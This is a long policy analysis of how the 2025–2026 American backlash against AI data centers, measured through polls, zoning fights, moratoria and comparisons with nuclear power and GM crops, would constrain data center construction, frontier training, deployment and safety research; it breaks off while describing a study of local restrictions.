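# Which parts of AI development a broad public backlash would constrain

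## The four parts of AI development and what the public objects to

The backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is broad public opposition that shows in votes, protests, lawsuits, strikes and refusals to buy as well as in opinion polls. It grew quickly in the United States during 2025 and 2026. Its main target has been data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers on which companies develop and run AI models. Town and county boards have rejected projects, New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers, and candidates in the November 2026 elections rushed to take positions on the issue.

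Opposition can stop something only where somebody has the power to refuse it, as a county board does when it votes on a rezoning or a union does when it bargains over a contract. These decisions are veto points, and AI development passes through many at some stages and almost none at others. The question is which stages a broad backlash would slow, and how slowing only those stages would affect the risks of advanced AI.

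Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protest against AI often has no clear object. One of their examples is the vandalism of Mila, a research institute in Montréal, where activists left a slogan on the walls about burning data centers. Different people have the power to stop research institutes and data centers. Working out what a backlash would constrain therefore requires treating four parts of AI development separately: building data centers, training the most capable models, selling AI to the public, and researching how to make it safe.

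### How a model comes about and reaches users

A data center for AI holds racks of specialized chips, thousands in all, along with the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The chips supply compute, the computing capacity that every later step uses. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, with large clusters in Virginia, Texas and California (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*). Many of them store photos or run bank websites and have little to do with AI. The biggest new ones belong mostly to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Fortune (2026) put the capital spending of the largest American technology companies at a record $725 billion, most of it for data centers. About 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Pew figures in Axios' *Data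 centers become the face of AI backlash*, so many of the officials now voting on these projects have never dealt with one before.

Training produces the model. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program combines with a user's text to calculate a likely next word. The weights start as random numbers. During training, computers process an enormous body of text, compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and similar adjustments make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The chips doing this work must constantly exchange adjustments, so companies concentrate a large training run on one campus or on a few campuses with very fast links between them.

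Frontier training includes a company's final large training run and the many smaller models its researchers train beforehand to find out which data, designs and settings work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies that do it. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about the environmental effects of data centers and worries about advanced AI, estimates that frontier training takes place at maybe a dozen campuses. The researchers work in ordinary offices, many of them in San Francisco and London, and a zoning board that rejects a data center has no say over those offices.

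Inference means running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. The weights no longer change and each user's request is independent of the others, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Deployment means offering the model to customers as a chatbot, a coding tool or a service that other firms build into their own products. Stopping deployment leaves a company free to train its next model. According to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic in mid-2026 from serving two of its models to foreign nationals over a security concern, and Anthropic, to be sure of complying, shut them down for all users until the department lifted the ban.

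Safety research is work to understand, test, align or monitor AI systems so that they cause less harm. Aligning a model means getting it to pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers also test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and build tools to monitor them as they run. Teams at AI companies do a large part of this work. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit evaluators such as METR in California, and university groups do much of the rest. They need access to recent models and some compute, but far less land and power than a training campus.

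Experiments, training runs, inference and safety tests can all use the same sort of chip, often in the same building. When a company runs short of compute, it decides which of them to cut, and people who block a data center have no part in that decision.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Nearly all the polling concerns data center construction. In March 2026 Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026), published in May, reported that 71 percent of respondents were opposed (48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat) and 27 percent were in favor. Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 53 percent in the same survey and has never exceeded 63 percent.

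Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, has repeatedly asked registered voters the same question about having a data center near their home. In August 2025, 43 percent were in favor and 42 percent were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51 percent in February 2026 and 71 percent in May, when support was 21 percent. Heatmap (2026) based the May figures on 4,118 interviews. By August 2026, opposition had reached 75 percent.

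Other pollsters who asked about a local data center got lower figures. Axios reported one of these polls, by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, includes results from the firm Public First. Two university groups also got lower figures. The University of Pennsylvania group's results are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and the University of Virginia group's are in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported Gallup's sample size.

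| Pollster | Reported by | Fieldwork in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Jones | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | Axios | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 34% |
| Embold Research | Heatmap | May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters | 71% |
| University of Virginia | National Security Institute | June | about 3,200 adults | 65% |
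| SSRS | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Public First | ITIF | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | 46% |
| Embold Research | NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |

The two May polls are 37 points apart, and the two August polls, from nearly the same week, are 29 apart. Some of the spread comes from the answer options. Gallup offered no middle option, while the Annenberg survey did and a quarter of respondents chose it. That can hardly explain Milltown's result, in which supporters outnumbered opponents 38 percent to 34. Even so, 49 percent of Milltown's respondents supported a moratorium (a temporary official halt) on new data centers, and 16 percent opposed one.

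These polls differ so widely that no single estimate of opposition deserves much trust. The upward trend is much more certain, because pollsters who repeated their own question found opposition rising. Annenberg's figure rose 12 points in about four months. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), 28 percent opposed a data center within three miles of their home in January, and 50 percent did in October. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found a majority of voters still opposed in late November, after the midterm elections.

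Marquette University's law school instead asks whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Marquette Law School (2026) interviewed 982 adults nationwide in April, and 69 percent said they do, up from 62 percent in January, as The Center Square reported. The share rose faster in the school's home state of Wisconsin, from 55 percent in October 2025 to 70 percent in February 2026. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, called this "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in its 14 years, according to Marquette Law School (2026). The share rose from 56 to 85 percent among Wisconsin Democrats but barely changed among Republicans. The parties are closer together nationally, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told both Gallup and Annenberg that they would oppose a local data center.

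The Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026 and found opinion less settled. A quarter had heard nothing about data centers. Gramlich and colleagues reported in March that 39 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent thought they were mostly good. Views on home energy costs were about as lopsided, but more people thought data centers were good than bad for local jobs and tax revenue. People who had heard a lot were the most negative. Among them, 67 percent thought data centers were bad for energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. Pew asked again later in the year, and Kennedy (2026) reported in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that views had become more negative and many people were still unsure.

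Only 8 percent of opponents in the Milltown poll knew of a data center near their home. That figure is hard to interpret without the same one for supporters, since most Americans may not know of one nearby. But an April Pew poll that Axios cites also found that living near an existing or planned site makes little difference to people's views. Most opponents, then, are reacting to something other than a data center they have seen.

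### What the anger is about

Masley thinks opponents of data centers are reacting to what they have read and heard about the centers, and that AI plays a small part. His main evidence is an April Gallup survey that let people explain their position in their own words. Half the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or utility bills. Negative views of AI in general came up in 14 percent of answers and specific worries about AI in 13 percent. Gallup did not report the overlap, so the share who mentioned AI is between 14 and 27 percent.

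He adds that the companies behind the data centers are popular (8 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Amazon, 5 percent of Google) and that people are happy to have an Amazon warehouse nearby. The timing also supports his reading. Over the four months in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no change beyond the margin of error in the share of people who expected AI to affect the country negatively (42 percent in the spring, 39 percent in the summer). Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about the technology than nonusers, yet 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. That gap should be larger if feelings about AI drove the opposition.

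A rival explanation, common among commentators who follow AI closely, is that local costs account for little of the hostility. Heatmap's respondents would now sooner accept a coal power plant than a data center, a result the Washington Examiner quotes in exasperation, although the coal plant would do far more damage to their lungs. Transmission lines, which burn nothing and use no water, poll almost as badly as coal plants. The commentators infer that people oppose data centers because they distrust AI, big technology companies and large construction projects in general, and only afterward pick up water and bills as reasons. If so, correcting the facts would win over only a few percent.

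The transmission-line comparison is weaker than it looks. Resource Media, a communications nonprofit, studied rural residents of the Upper Midwest and found that support for a new line dropped when people heard it might draw a data center to the area. Some of the dislike of power lines may be dislike of data centers, which would make the lines a poor control. And if people object to both, that suggests they resist building things in general, not AI in particular.

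Polls that keep the building constant and change its purpose give better evidence of AI's role. Public First asked about building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points. For data centers that train AI models, opponents led by 2, so naming AI lowered net support by 20 points. In the same poll, net support was plus 21 for a local warehouse and minus 20 for a local data center, a gap of 41 points. The comparison is rough because the first questions were about the country and the second were about the respondent's own community, but it suggests that AI could account for about half of the gap between warehouses and data centers. Masley's partial answer to such results is that people may assume, correctly, that AI data centers are much larger than older ones.

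Researchers comparing data centers with other facilities have reached opposite conclusions. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard professor of government, surveyed 1,000 people in November 2025 and concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects, according to the Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported that general quality of life counted for twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. The Virginia group later ran a randomized experiment with data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but that when they judge data centers they are judging the AI industry. Ansolabehere's survey came before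 most of the rise in opposition, so both conclusions may have been correct at the time.

People's answers about their motives also depend on how pollsters ask. The Virginia group's June survey listed five factors, including AI development, and close to 80 percent of respondents said all five had influenced them. At most 27 percent of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned AI when asked to answer in their own words. When Public First (2026) made people choose, they chose resources and costs, with water first. AI seems to be a reason that most people will agree to but few will rank first.

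Together, the polls support Masley's view of what changed. Attitudes to AI stayed flat, so they cannot by themselves explain a jump in opposition. They may well explain why so many people readily believed the bad news about water and power. Masley comes close to granting this when he writes that people's views of AI are too mixed to make them check what they hear.

If Masley is right, opposition should shrink if developers pay the full cost of their electricity and stop drawing fresh water, and any that remained would be directed at the buildings. A town that got its way would not go on to demand limits on training runs or chatbots, and would not much mind if the data center were built in the next state. Some evidence suggests that terms matter. In a POLITICO poll reported by E&E News, a $10 rise in monthly energy bills was enough to halve support for a local data center. The National Security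 Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent would accept only a payment above $1 million. But improvements can reduce opposition only if people believe they have happened, and Masley fears that the negative claims are now "locked in". He also withdrew one hopeful piece of evidence, a Rainey Center result in which support "swings by a net +31 points" once voters hear that data centers recycle water. That figure counts people who felt somewhat more favorable, whether or not they changed sides.

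If distrust of AI is the real cause, cheaper power and recycled water would do little to reduce the opposition. Opponents would find new objections to the same buildings, and where they could not stop a building, they would turn to other targets within reach, such as an employer's automation plans, a product aimed at children or a candidate's record. Platformer's Casey Newton sees fear for jobs as a primary anxiety behind the opposition. No utility agreement can settle that grievance, and a union could readily take it up. If people simply dislike construction, they would oppose the next power line or gas plant, which would not constrain research labs.

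Another possibility is that secrecy angers people. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) sorted the arguments against data centers in 102,328 Reddit comments. Resource use made up 43 percent of the arguments, and contested siting and secrecy made up 34 percent. Reddit's users are not representative of the country. The objections to siting and secrecy are about how officials and companies make decisions, so paying the electricity bill does not address them.

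Public pressure to regulate AI itself can arise even if anger over data centers does not spread. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent of respondents, including 58 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The overall share was the same in the spring, before opposition to data centers jumped.

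## How public opposition turns into a limit on a technology

Opponents of AI may be unable to keep Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, but they can object to a new data center at a council meeting. Lila Shroff made this point in The Atlantic, as The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* reported in June 2026. Local officials can block the building but not the model, even if people are just as angry about the model.

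Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which public alarm is enough to produce regulation. It describes a cycle in which promoters praise a new technology, problems pile up, the public calls for intervention and policymakers write rules. That may be right over decades, but it doesn't explain which rules arrive first, how much they stop, or why Europe has refused for a quarter of a century to grow most genetically modified crops while importing them in large quantities.

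### Five tests and a product

Anger has to get through several steps before it limits anything, and it can fail at any of them. Five tests cover those steps.

1. Can the public see the activity? Neighbors see and hear a data center. From outside, a training run looks like any other use of the same chips.
2. Does a veto point exist? A rezoning needs a vote. Nobody in the United States needs a permit to train a model.
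3. Can opponents reach whoever decides? Residents can vote out a county board, but they have much less influence over a federal agency or a company's directors.
4. Can the activity move? A blocked project may reappear in another county or country, under another owner, or in a different form.
5. Can a higher authority overrule the refusal? In Utah, officials overrode local opposition to approve a data center that will use more than twice as much energy as the whole state, according to a USA Today column that The Week quotes.

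Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar list in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* by tracing 43 disputes in which workers, citizens or campaign groups made demands of the people responsible for an AI system. The factors that shaped the outcomes included how tangible the harm was, how visible the campaign became, whether the institution had an alternative to the contested system, and whether anyone had the jurisdiction to enforce a decision. For example, European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but it did not comply, and it had no office or assets in the European Union for them to pursue. Because the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, the study can't show how often opposition succeeds, but it suggests that victories are often partial or reversible.

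The tests can be combined into a rough measure of how much opposition slows an activity:

*average delay = share exposed × chance of a block × share not displaced × length of the delay*

The share exposed is the fraction of planned activity that depends on a decision opponents can influence. The chance of a block is the fraction of that exposed activity that someone refuses or halts. The share not displaced is the fraction of blocked activity that does not go ahead elsewhere or by other means, and the length of the delay is how long that activity waits. Multiplying the four gives the average delay, in months, across everything the companies had planned.

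Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of an activity is exposed to a veto and opponents block a fifth of that. Half of what they block moves elsewhere, and the other half waits 24 months. The average delay across the whole activity is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 24, or about 1.4 months. If only 2 percent of an activity is exposed, but opponents block all of it and none of it moves elsewhere, the same 24-month wait produces an average delay of about half a month. Equally strong opposition can therefore limit some activities more than others, because the delay depends on how much of the activity is exposed as well as how often opponents succeed.

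Visibility, veto points and reach determine what share of a technology is exposed to opposition and how likely it is to be blocked. Mobility determines how much of it moves elsewhere. A higher authority can prevent a block in advance or shorten the delay it causes.

The formula is only an accounting device, and it has several limitations. A permanent ban has no end date, so any calculation needs a cutoff, such as ten years. The formula also leaves out the time lost by projects that move. Its factors affect one another, too. Developers avoid hostile counties, which lowers the chance that their projects will be blocked, but each new restriction leaves them fewer places to build. If companies have spare capacity, an average delay in one input, such as buildings, may delay the final product by less.

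### Why public attention weakens companies

The visibility test is based on the work of Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who studied the rules governing corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. His main finding was that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2010, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). Salience here means an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues, a definition that *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes from his book. When most voters are indifferent, managers get favorable rules through lobbying, personal networks and expert committees on which their own people often sit, but politicians have to worry about what voters think once voters care about the issue.

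In a later essay, however, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper stressed that the public has limited attention and can discipline policy on only a few issues. A fight over data centers may therefore leave other AI policy with as little public attention as before. It could even help companies on other issues, if reporters and legislators have less time for rules on training.

Business does not always lose a noisy dispute. Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis but kept its bargains with German carmakers, whose factories the country's growth depended on. Culpepper takes this as evidence that business power differs from firm to firm. A government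 under public pressure can respond by acting against the companies it needs least.

### Why the threat to build elsewhere fails

For most of the last century, American towns competed for large private investments. Paul Peterson's *City Limits* (1981) attributes this to cities' limited powers. Cities can't keep outsiders from entering, control imports, or stop capital from leaving, so they look after their tax base. In his account, attracting investment serves the interests of the city as a whole.

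In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), Molotch argued that the same competition benefited landowners, developers, bankers and the local newspaper, whose advertising grew with the population. Other residents got traffic, pollution and often higher taxes. He argued that a town's growth "distributes jobs" without adding to the national total, and that newcomers take many of the jobs a new factory brings. Half of the 25 metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1960s had above-average unemployment at the end of the decade. A 1970 study found that Palo Alto would save money by buying its foothills at full market price instead of letting developers build there.

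If Peterson is right, a county that refuses a data center gives up something its residents need, and refusals should become rarer as budgets tighten. Molotch's theory implies that most residents lose little by refusing. It fits data centers better than factories, because data centers usually bring few permanent jobs. But they can bring a lot of tax revenue, and a county with a shrinking school budget may decide it needs the money, as Peterson's theory predicts.

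A company that wants a tax break or a quick permit can threaten to build in the next county. The threat works on officials who want the project but not on people who oppose it, because the company would be doing what they asked. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, uses this to explain why technology firms accustomed to making towns compete with each other were surprised by the resistance. Fifty years earlier, Molotch had predicted that this threat would lose some of its force if antigrowth movements took over local government. He called his forecasts speculative and admitted that history gave little reason to expect such movements to last.

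Local limits on housing lasted, and homeowners controlled them. *The Rise of the Homevoters* (Fischel 2016) argues that inflation turned houses into an investment that owners couldn't insure against unwanted development nearby. Owner-occupied housing rose from 21 percent of household wealth in 1970 to 30 percent in 1979. In the suburbs, homeowners elected sympathetic officials. Where developers had more political influence, homeowners joined environmental groups and won extra layers of review, so that a council's approval was no longer final. Petter Törnberg goes further and describes a coalition of homeowners, landlords and officials that profits from keeping housing scarce. In both accounts, opponents can create veto points as well as use existing ones, so a count of today's veto points may underestimate what a lasting movement could do.

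A company's threat to leave can still frighten residents who want better terms for a data center. Miklian distinguishes these residents, and those who want time to study the project, from people who want it kept out. The company also has allies among landowners who would sell to it. In New York, Miklian notes, towns were more likely to ban fracking where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. Permits also give a developer rights under the rules in force when officials issue them, so a late refusal may bind only later applicants.

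When a company can build elsewhere, a county can easily refuse, since residents who don't want the building lose nothing when it leaves. The refusal also does the industry almost no harm, because the building goes up in another place. Refusals become a serious problem for the company only if so many places refuse that it runs out of good sites. It then has a strong reason to ask a state legislature or Congress to take the decision away from counties.

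### Nuclear power: opposition, cost and demand

American utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear generating units a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the federal nuclear agency, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country ended up with just under 100 gigawatts. Utilities canceled more than 100 units between 1972 and 1983, and eventually abandoned almost half of the 253 reactors they had ordered.

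Opponents of nuclear power had many opportunities to block it. Every reactor needed a federal license, and state commissions decided what utilities could charge customers. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), environmentalists campaigned on safety, local politicians built careers on opposing plants, and consumer advocates entered rate proceedings expressly to dismantle the economic case for nuclear power.

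California's experience with nuclear power shows the difference it makes when opponents of a technology have a legal way to block it. In 1976 the state barred new reactors until the problem of radioactive waste was solved, and the planned Sundesert plant was cancelled two years later. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, ruling that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety but that a state could refuse a plant on economic grounds. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, opponents tried a ten-day blockade in 1981, and police arrested more than 1,900 people. The plant was nearly finished by then, and it began commercial operation in 1985.

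Most accounts from the time nevertheless put slowing demand first. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives five reasons for canceled and delayed power plants. The first two are the sharp slowdown in electricity demand after 1974 and the difficulty of financing construction. Regulation and the acceptability of nuclear power come third and fourth. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* (1983) called slowing demand a bigger deterrent than regulation or fears about safety. Electricity consumption had grown by about 5 percent a year in the 1970s but fell by about 2 percent in 1982. *Trends in nuclear power* disputed the industry's complaint that federal overregulation was to blame, and listed falling demand growth and cost overruns ahead of concern about risk.

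In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need as much electricity as 3,000 large reactors could produce. Actual demand would have required about 500, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. So even with no opponents and no competitors, the industry would have had no use for five-sixths of the projected capacity. Roughly 100 reactors were running, and opposition can explain only part of the gap between 100 and 500, because construction costs and cheap coal and gas also contributed.

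Many nuclear proposals were already unviable by 1976, three years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The rival account attributes the American nuclear industry's decline to that accident, which turned many people against nuclear power and led to much stricter regulation. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* acknowledges the role of protests and accidents but concludes that the industry never solved its own technical and economic problems.

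Cost and opposition are hard to separate because each fed the other. Utilities paid interest on half-built plants, so every month of hearings made the plants more expensive. Houston Lighting and Power ordered the Allens Creek plant in 1973 and canceled it in 1982, after long public hearings and court action during which costs rose. Federal licensing in the 1970s also tended to take longer when states intervened. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants around the world were sensitive to political decentralization, as one would expect if local power to block projects matters. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the 1986 accident slowed the growth of nuclear power worldwide, mainly through longer construction delays in democracies.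 The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian interprets as a sign of political capture by rival energy companies.

Opposition was thus probably a secondary cause of the American decline, and it did most of its damage by delaying plants whose economics were getting worse. The product doesn't capture this, because it counts a delay as a wait after which the project resumes. By the time a reactor delayed in 1975 could resume, there was no longer demand for it. AI companies in 2026 are spending record sums on data centers, so a delayed project usually still has a customer. If that spending collapsed, delays that now set projects back by months could end them.

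### Genetically modified crops: a ban with imports

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. European opponents soon found that supermarkets could refuse to stock the products and governments could withhold approval. During 1999, Britain's largest supermarket chains promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand foods, and in June of that year five governments announced that they would block new authorizations. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

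The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delay in approving genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unlawful. Approvals had resumed by then, mostly for imports, and cultivation hardly changed. The ruling couldn't make farmers plant the crops or shoppers buy them. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation without having to prove a risk to health or the environment. Seventeen countries banned it across their whole territory, and two others did so in part of theirs.

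The limit on growing these crops in Europe was therefore almost total, and it has lasted. In 2019 European farmers planted about 110,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all of it in Spain. Farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops that year, up from 1.7 million in 1996. But European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported soy, most of it GM. EU law requires a label on GM food and feed but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate the feed. Labelled GM foods largely disappeared from European shops, while imports of GM feed continued. Research moved too, and in 2012 the German company BASF shifted the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

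The product is therefore close to its maximum when measured by European cultivation, but small when measured by world cultivation. Any claim that opposition "stopped" a technology depends on which measure the speaker means.

Europe's refusal of GM crops affected other continents through trade. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004, when North American farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes, aid and export markets also kept GM crops out of most of Africa. A large buyer's refusal can reduce an activity in other countries as well as drive it there.

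Scholars disagree about how much of this the public caused. The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), give much of the credit to activists who understood that a few supermarket chains controlled the seed companies' access to European consumers. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman point instead to Europe's pesticide makers, which stood to lose sales to American seeds and had little reason to fight the restrictions. Both explanations can be true, and Qian's result for fossil fuels is similar. Public opposition seems to be more effective when a rival industry gains from the technology's rejection or at least doesn't resist it.

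### What to expect for the four parts of AI development

The table applies the tests to AI as things stood in late 2026.

| Part | Can the public see it? | Veto points | Can opponents reach them? | Can it move? | Who could overrule a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | Yes | Rezonings, permits, utility approvals | Easily | Yes, until many places refuse | States, Congress |
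| Frontier training | Hardly | None specific to training | Only by winning new laws | Yes, between campuses or abroad | Congress, for state laws |
| Consumer deployment | Yes | Laws, lawsuits, labor contracts, purchases | Often | Hardly, since customers stay put | Congress, higher courts |
| Safety research | Hardly | Almost none | Hardly | Yes | Little to overrule |

Opposition is likely to block far more data centers than any other kind of AI project, but total capacity will probably fall by much less than the number of blocked projects suggests. Developers will probably build most of the blocked capacity elsewhere, with longer average delays as refusals spread across whole regions. Evidence that developers seldom find another site for blocked projects would count against this prediction, as would a state or federal takeover of siting decisions that left local refusals with no effect.

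A public backlash should slow frontier training much less than data center construction. It would affect training mainly by limiting new data centers, and a company short of chips can take them from other uses before it cuts its most important training runs. This prediction would be wrong if a major developer postponed a model because a site was blocked, or if angry voters won a law that lets someone halt a training run.

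The tests suggest that limits on consumer products will be narrow but lasting. A company can't escape a state's rules while it serves customers there, but it can change a feature, add an age check or drop one use and keep selling the rest. Restrictions should therefore be concentrated where harms are visible, as with children's chatbots, or where the affected people are organized, as in unionized jobs. If public pressure forced a leading model out of a large market, that would show that the tests underestimate opponents' influence over consumer products.

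Safety research will probably face almost no direct obstruction, since few people see it and hardly anyone votes on it. Backlash is more likely to harm it indirectly, if blocked construction makes compute scarce and companies give their safety teams less of it.

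## How local opposition stops a data center

### From a land option to a finished building

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data center on farmland outside a small town. It would draw about as much power as 250,000 American homes. The project would go through roughly the same steps as most large projects in the United States, and residents would have far more influence at some steps than at others.

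The developer begins privately, looking for a large parcel near high-voltage lines and approaching the owners, often through a consultant or under the name of a shell company. It usually pays first for an option, the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a set period, so if the project fails it loses only the fee and its planning costs. Meanwhile it asks the utility about power and local officials about tax breaks. Some developers require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements first. These agreements have caused enough anger that some states now restrict them, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), a newsletter from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers.

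By the time residents hear of a project, officials may already have made promises. Miklian gives two examples. Officials in Waterloo, Iowa, had offered a developer a site for one dollar, along with tax breaks, before residents found out. The residents pressed for a pause on new data centers, and the council adopted one. In Oregon, officials and developers settled tax incentives, electricity supply and land use in one process, which helped make a project seem already decided.

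The invented project then needs a public vote, because the land's zoning allows farming but not a data center. The developer has to ask the town or county to rezone it. Typically a planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and an elected board decides. Residents have their best chance here, because boards have wide discretion over rezonings. The board can refuse, attach conditions on noise and water, or adopt a moratorium while it writes new rules. In some states, residents can also petition to put an approved rezoning on the ballot. But they may have to organize quickly. In the 15 counties where Miklian found that reporters had published the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or public meeting, the median notice was 12 days. Residents turned up, asked questions or spoke in 11 of those counties.

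A developer can avoid the rezoning vote by choosing land where the zoning already allows data centers. It can then build "by right", which means officials must approve any plans that meet written standards. Opponents of a by-right project have to get the standards changed, preferably before the developer files its plans.

The developer next needs permits for the building and for things like the exhaust from backup generators. Permitting also makes the project hard to undo. In some states, filing an application fixes the rules that apply to a project. In many others, the rules are fixed only once the developer has a valid permit and has spent substantial money relying on it. After that, a new ordinance generally binds only later projects, and a council that tries to stop this one is likely to lose in court. Residents can still challenge flaws in the approval, but most of the argument is now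 about the terms on which the developer will build.

The developer also needs a grid connection and usually applies for one during the zoning case. S&P Global quoted the head of NextEra Energy, the largest American electric utility by market value, as saying that connecting a large electricity user takes five to seven years in some areas. Residents can take part in state proceedings over new power lines and who pays for them, but state utility regulators answer to a much larger public than a county board does.

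Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis says the whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Residents therefore have the most power during a few months near the start of a project.

Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) found that data center projects canceled because of protest typically fail during land acquisition, zoning and planning. In the cases it describes, the developers had not yet invested in any physical infrastructure. Opponents can win more easily at this stage partly because the developer loses so little. It still has its money and its customer, and it may hold options on land elsewhere.

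### Birmingham, Saline Township and New Brunswick

In early 2026, residents and environmental groups in Birmingham, Alabama, asked the city to pause new data centers. The council held a public hearing on March 3 and voted unanimously for a 180-day moratorium on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The moratorium exempted two projects already in permitting: an expansion by the data center company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, a company that rents out computing capacity. It therefore did not help residents who wanted to stop those two projects. Independence, Missouri, also exempted a Nebius project that it was already reviewing when it adopted its own pause.

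A count of moratoria would include temporary pauses as wins for opponents. *The Rack Report* (2026), from the law firm Perkins Coie, calls temporary moratoria "time-outs" for rewriting land-use rules and distinguishes them from bans. A local government may lack the power to impose even a temporary moratorium. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to adopt one after hearing doubts about their legal authority.

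Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center before construction began, but the project went ahead anyway. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land, and the township settled. Work on the $16 billion project began within weeks of the vote against it, according to Fortune (2026). Fighting such a case can lead to legal bills that are large for a small township but a tiny part of the developer's project costs. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes more developers suing after local refusals, and some of them winning. So even a refusal made before construction may fail if the local government can't afford to defend it.

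In New Brunswick, New Jersey, a developer had suggested building a small data center in a redevelopment area but had not filed a proposal, so no developer had acquired rights under the existing plan. Local groups organized, and the city council removed data centers from the plan's permitted uses. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* concludes that the vote effectively ruled out any future data center in the district. The article also cites a vote in San Marcos as evidence that residents in some regions can now stop a project outright.

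Opponents clearly won in New Brunswick, but this did the industry little harm because the developer had committed few resources to the site and can still build in another city.

### Whether early restrictions prevent construction

Miklian's November 2026 study is the broadest attempt to find out how often local restrictions work. It combines four public sources into a list of 2,191 data center projects and matches them by county to 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. The restrictions come from 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide. Local governments adopted 534 of the restrictions in 2026. By October, only 19 had expired and officials had rescinded six.

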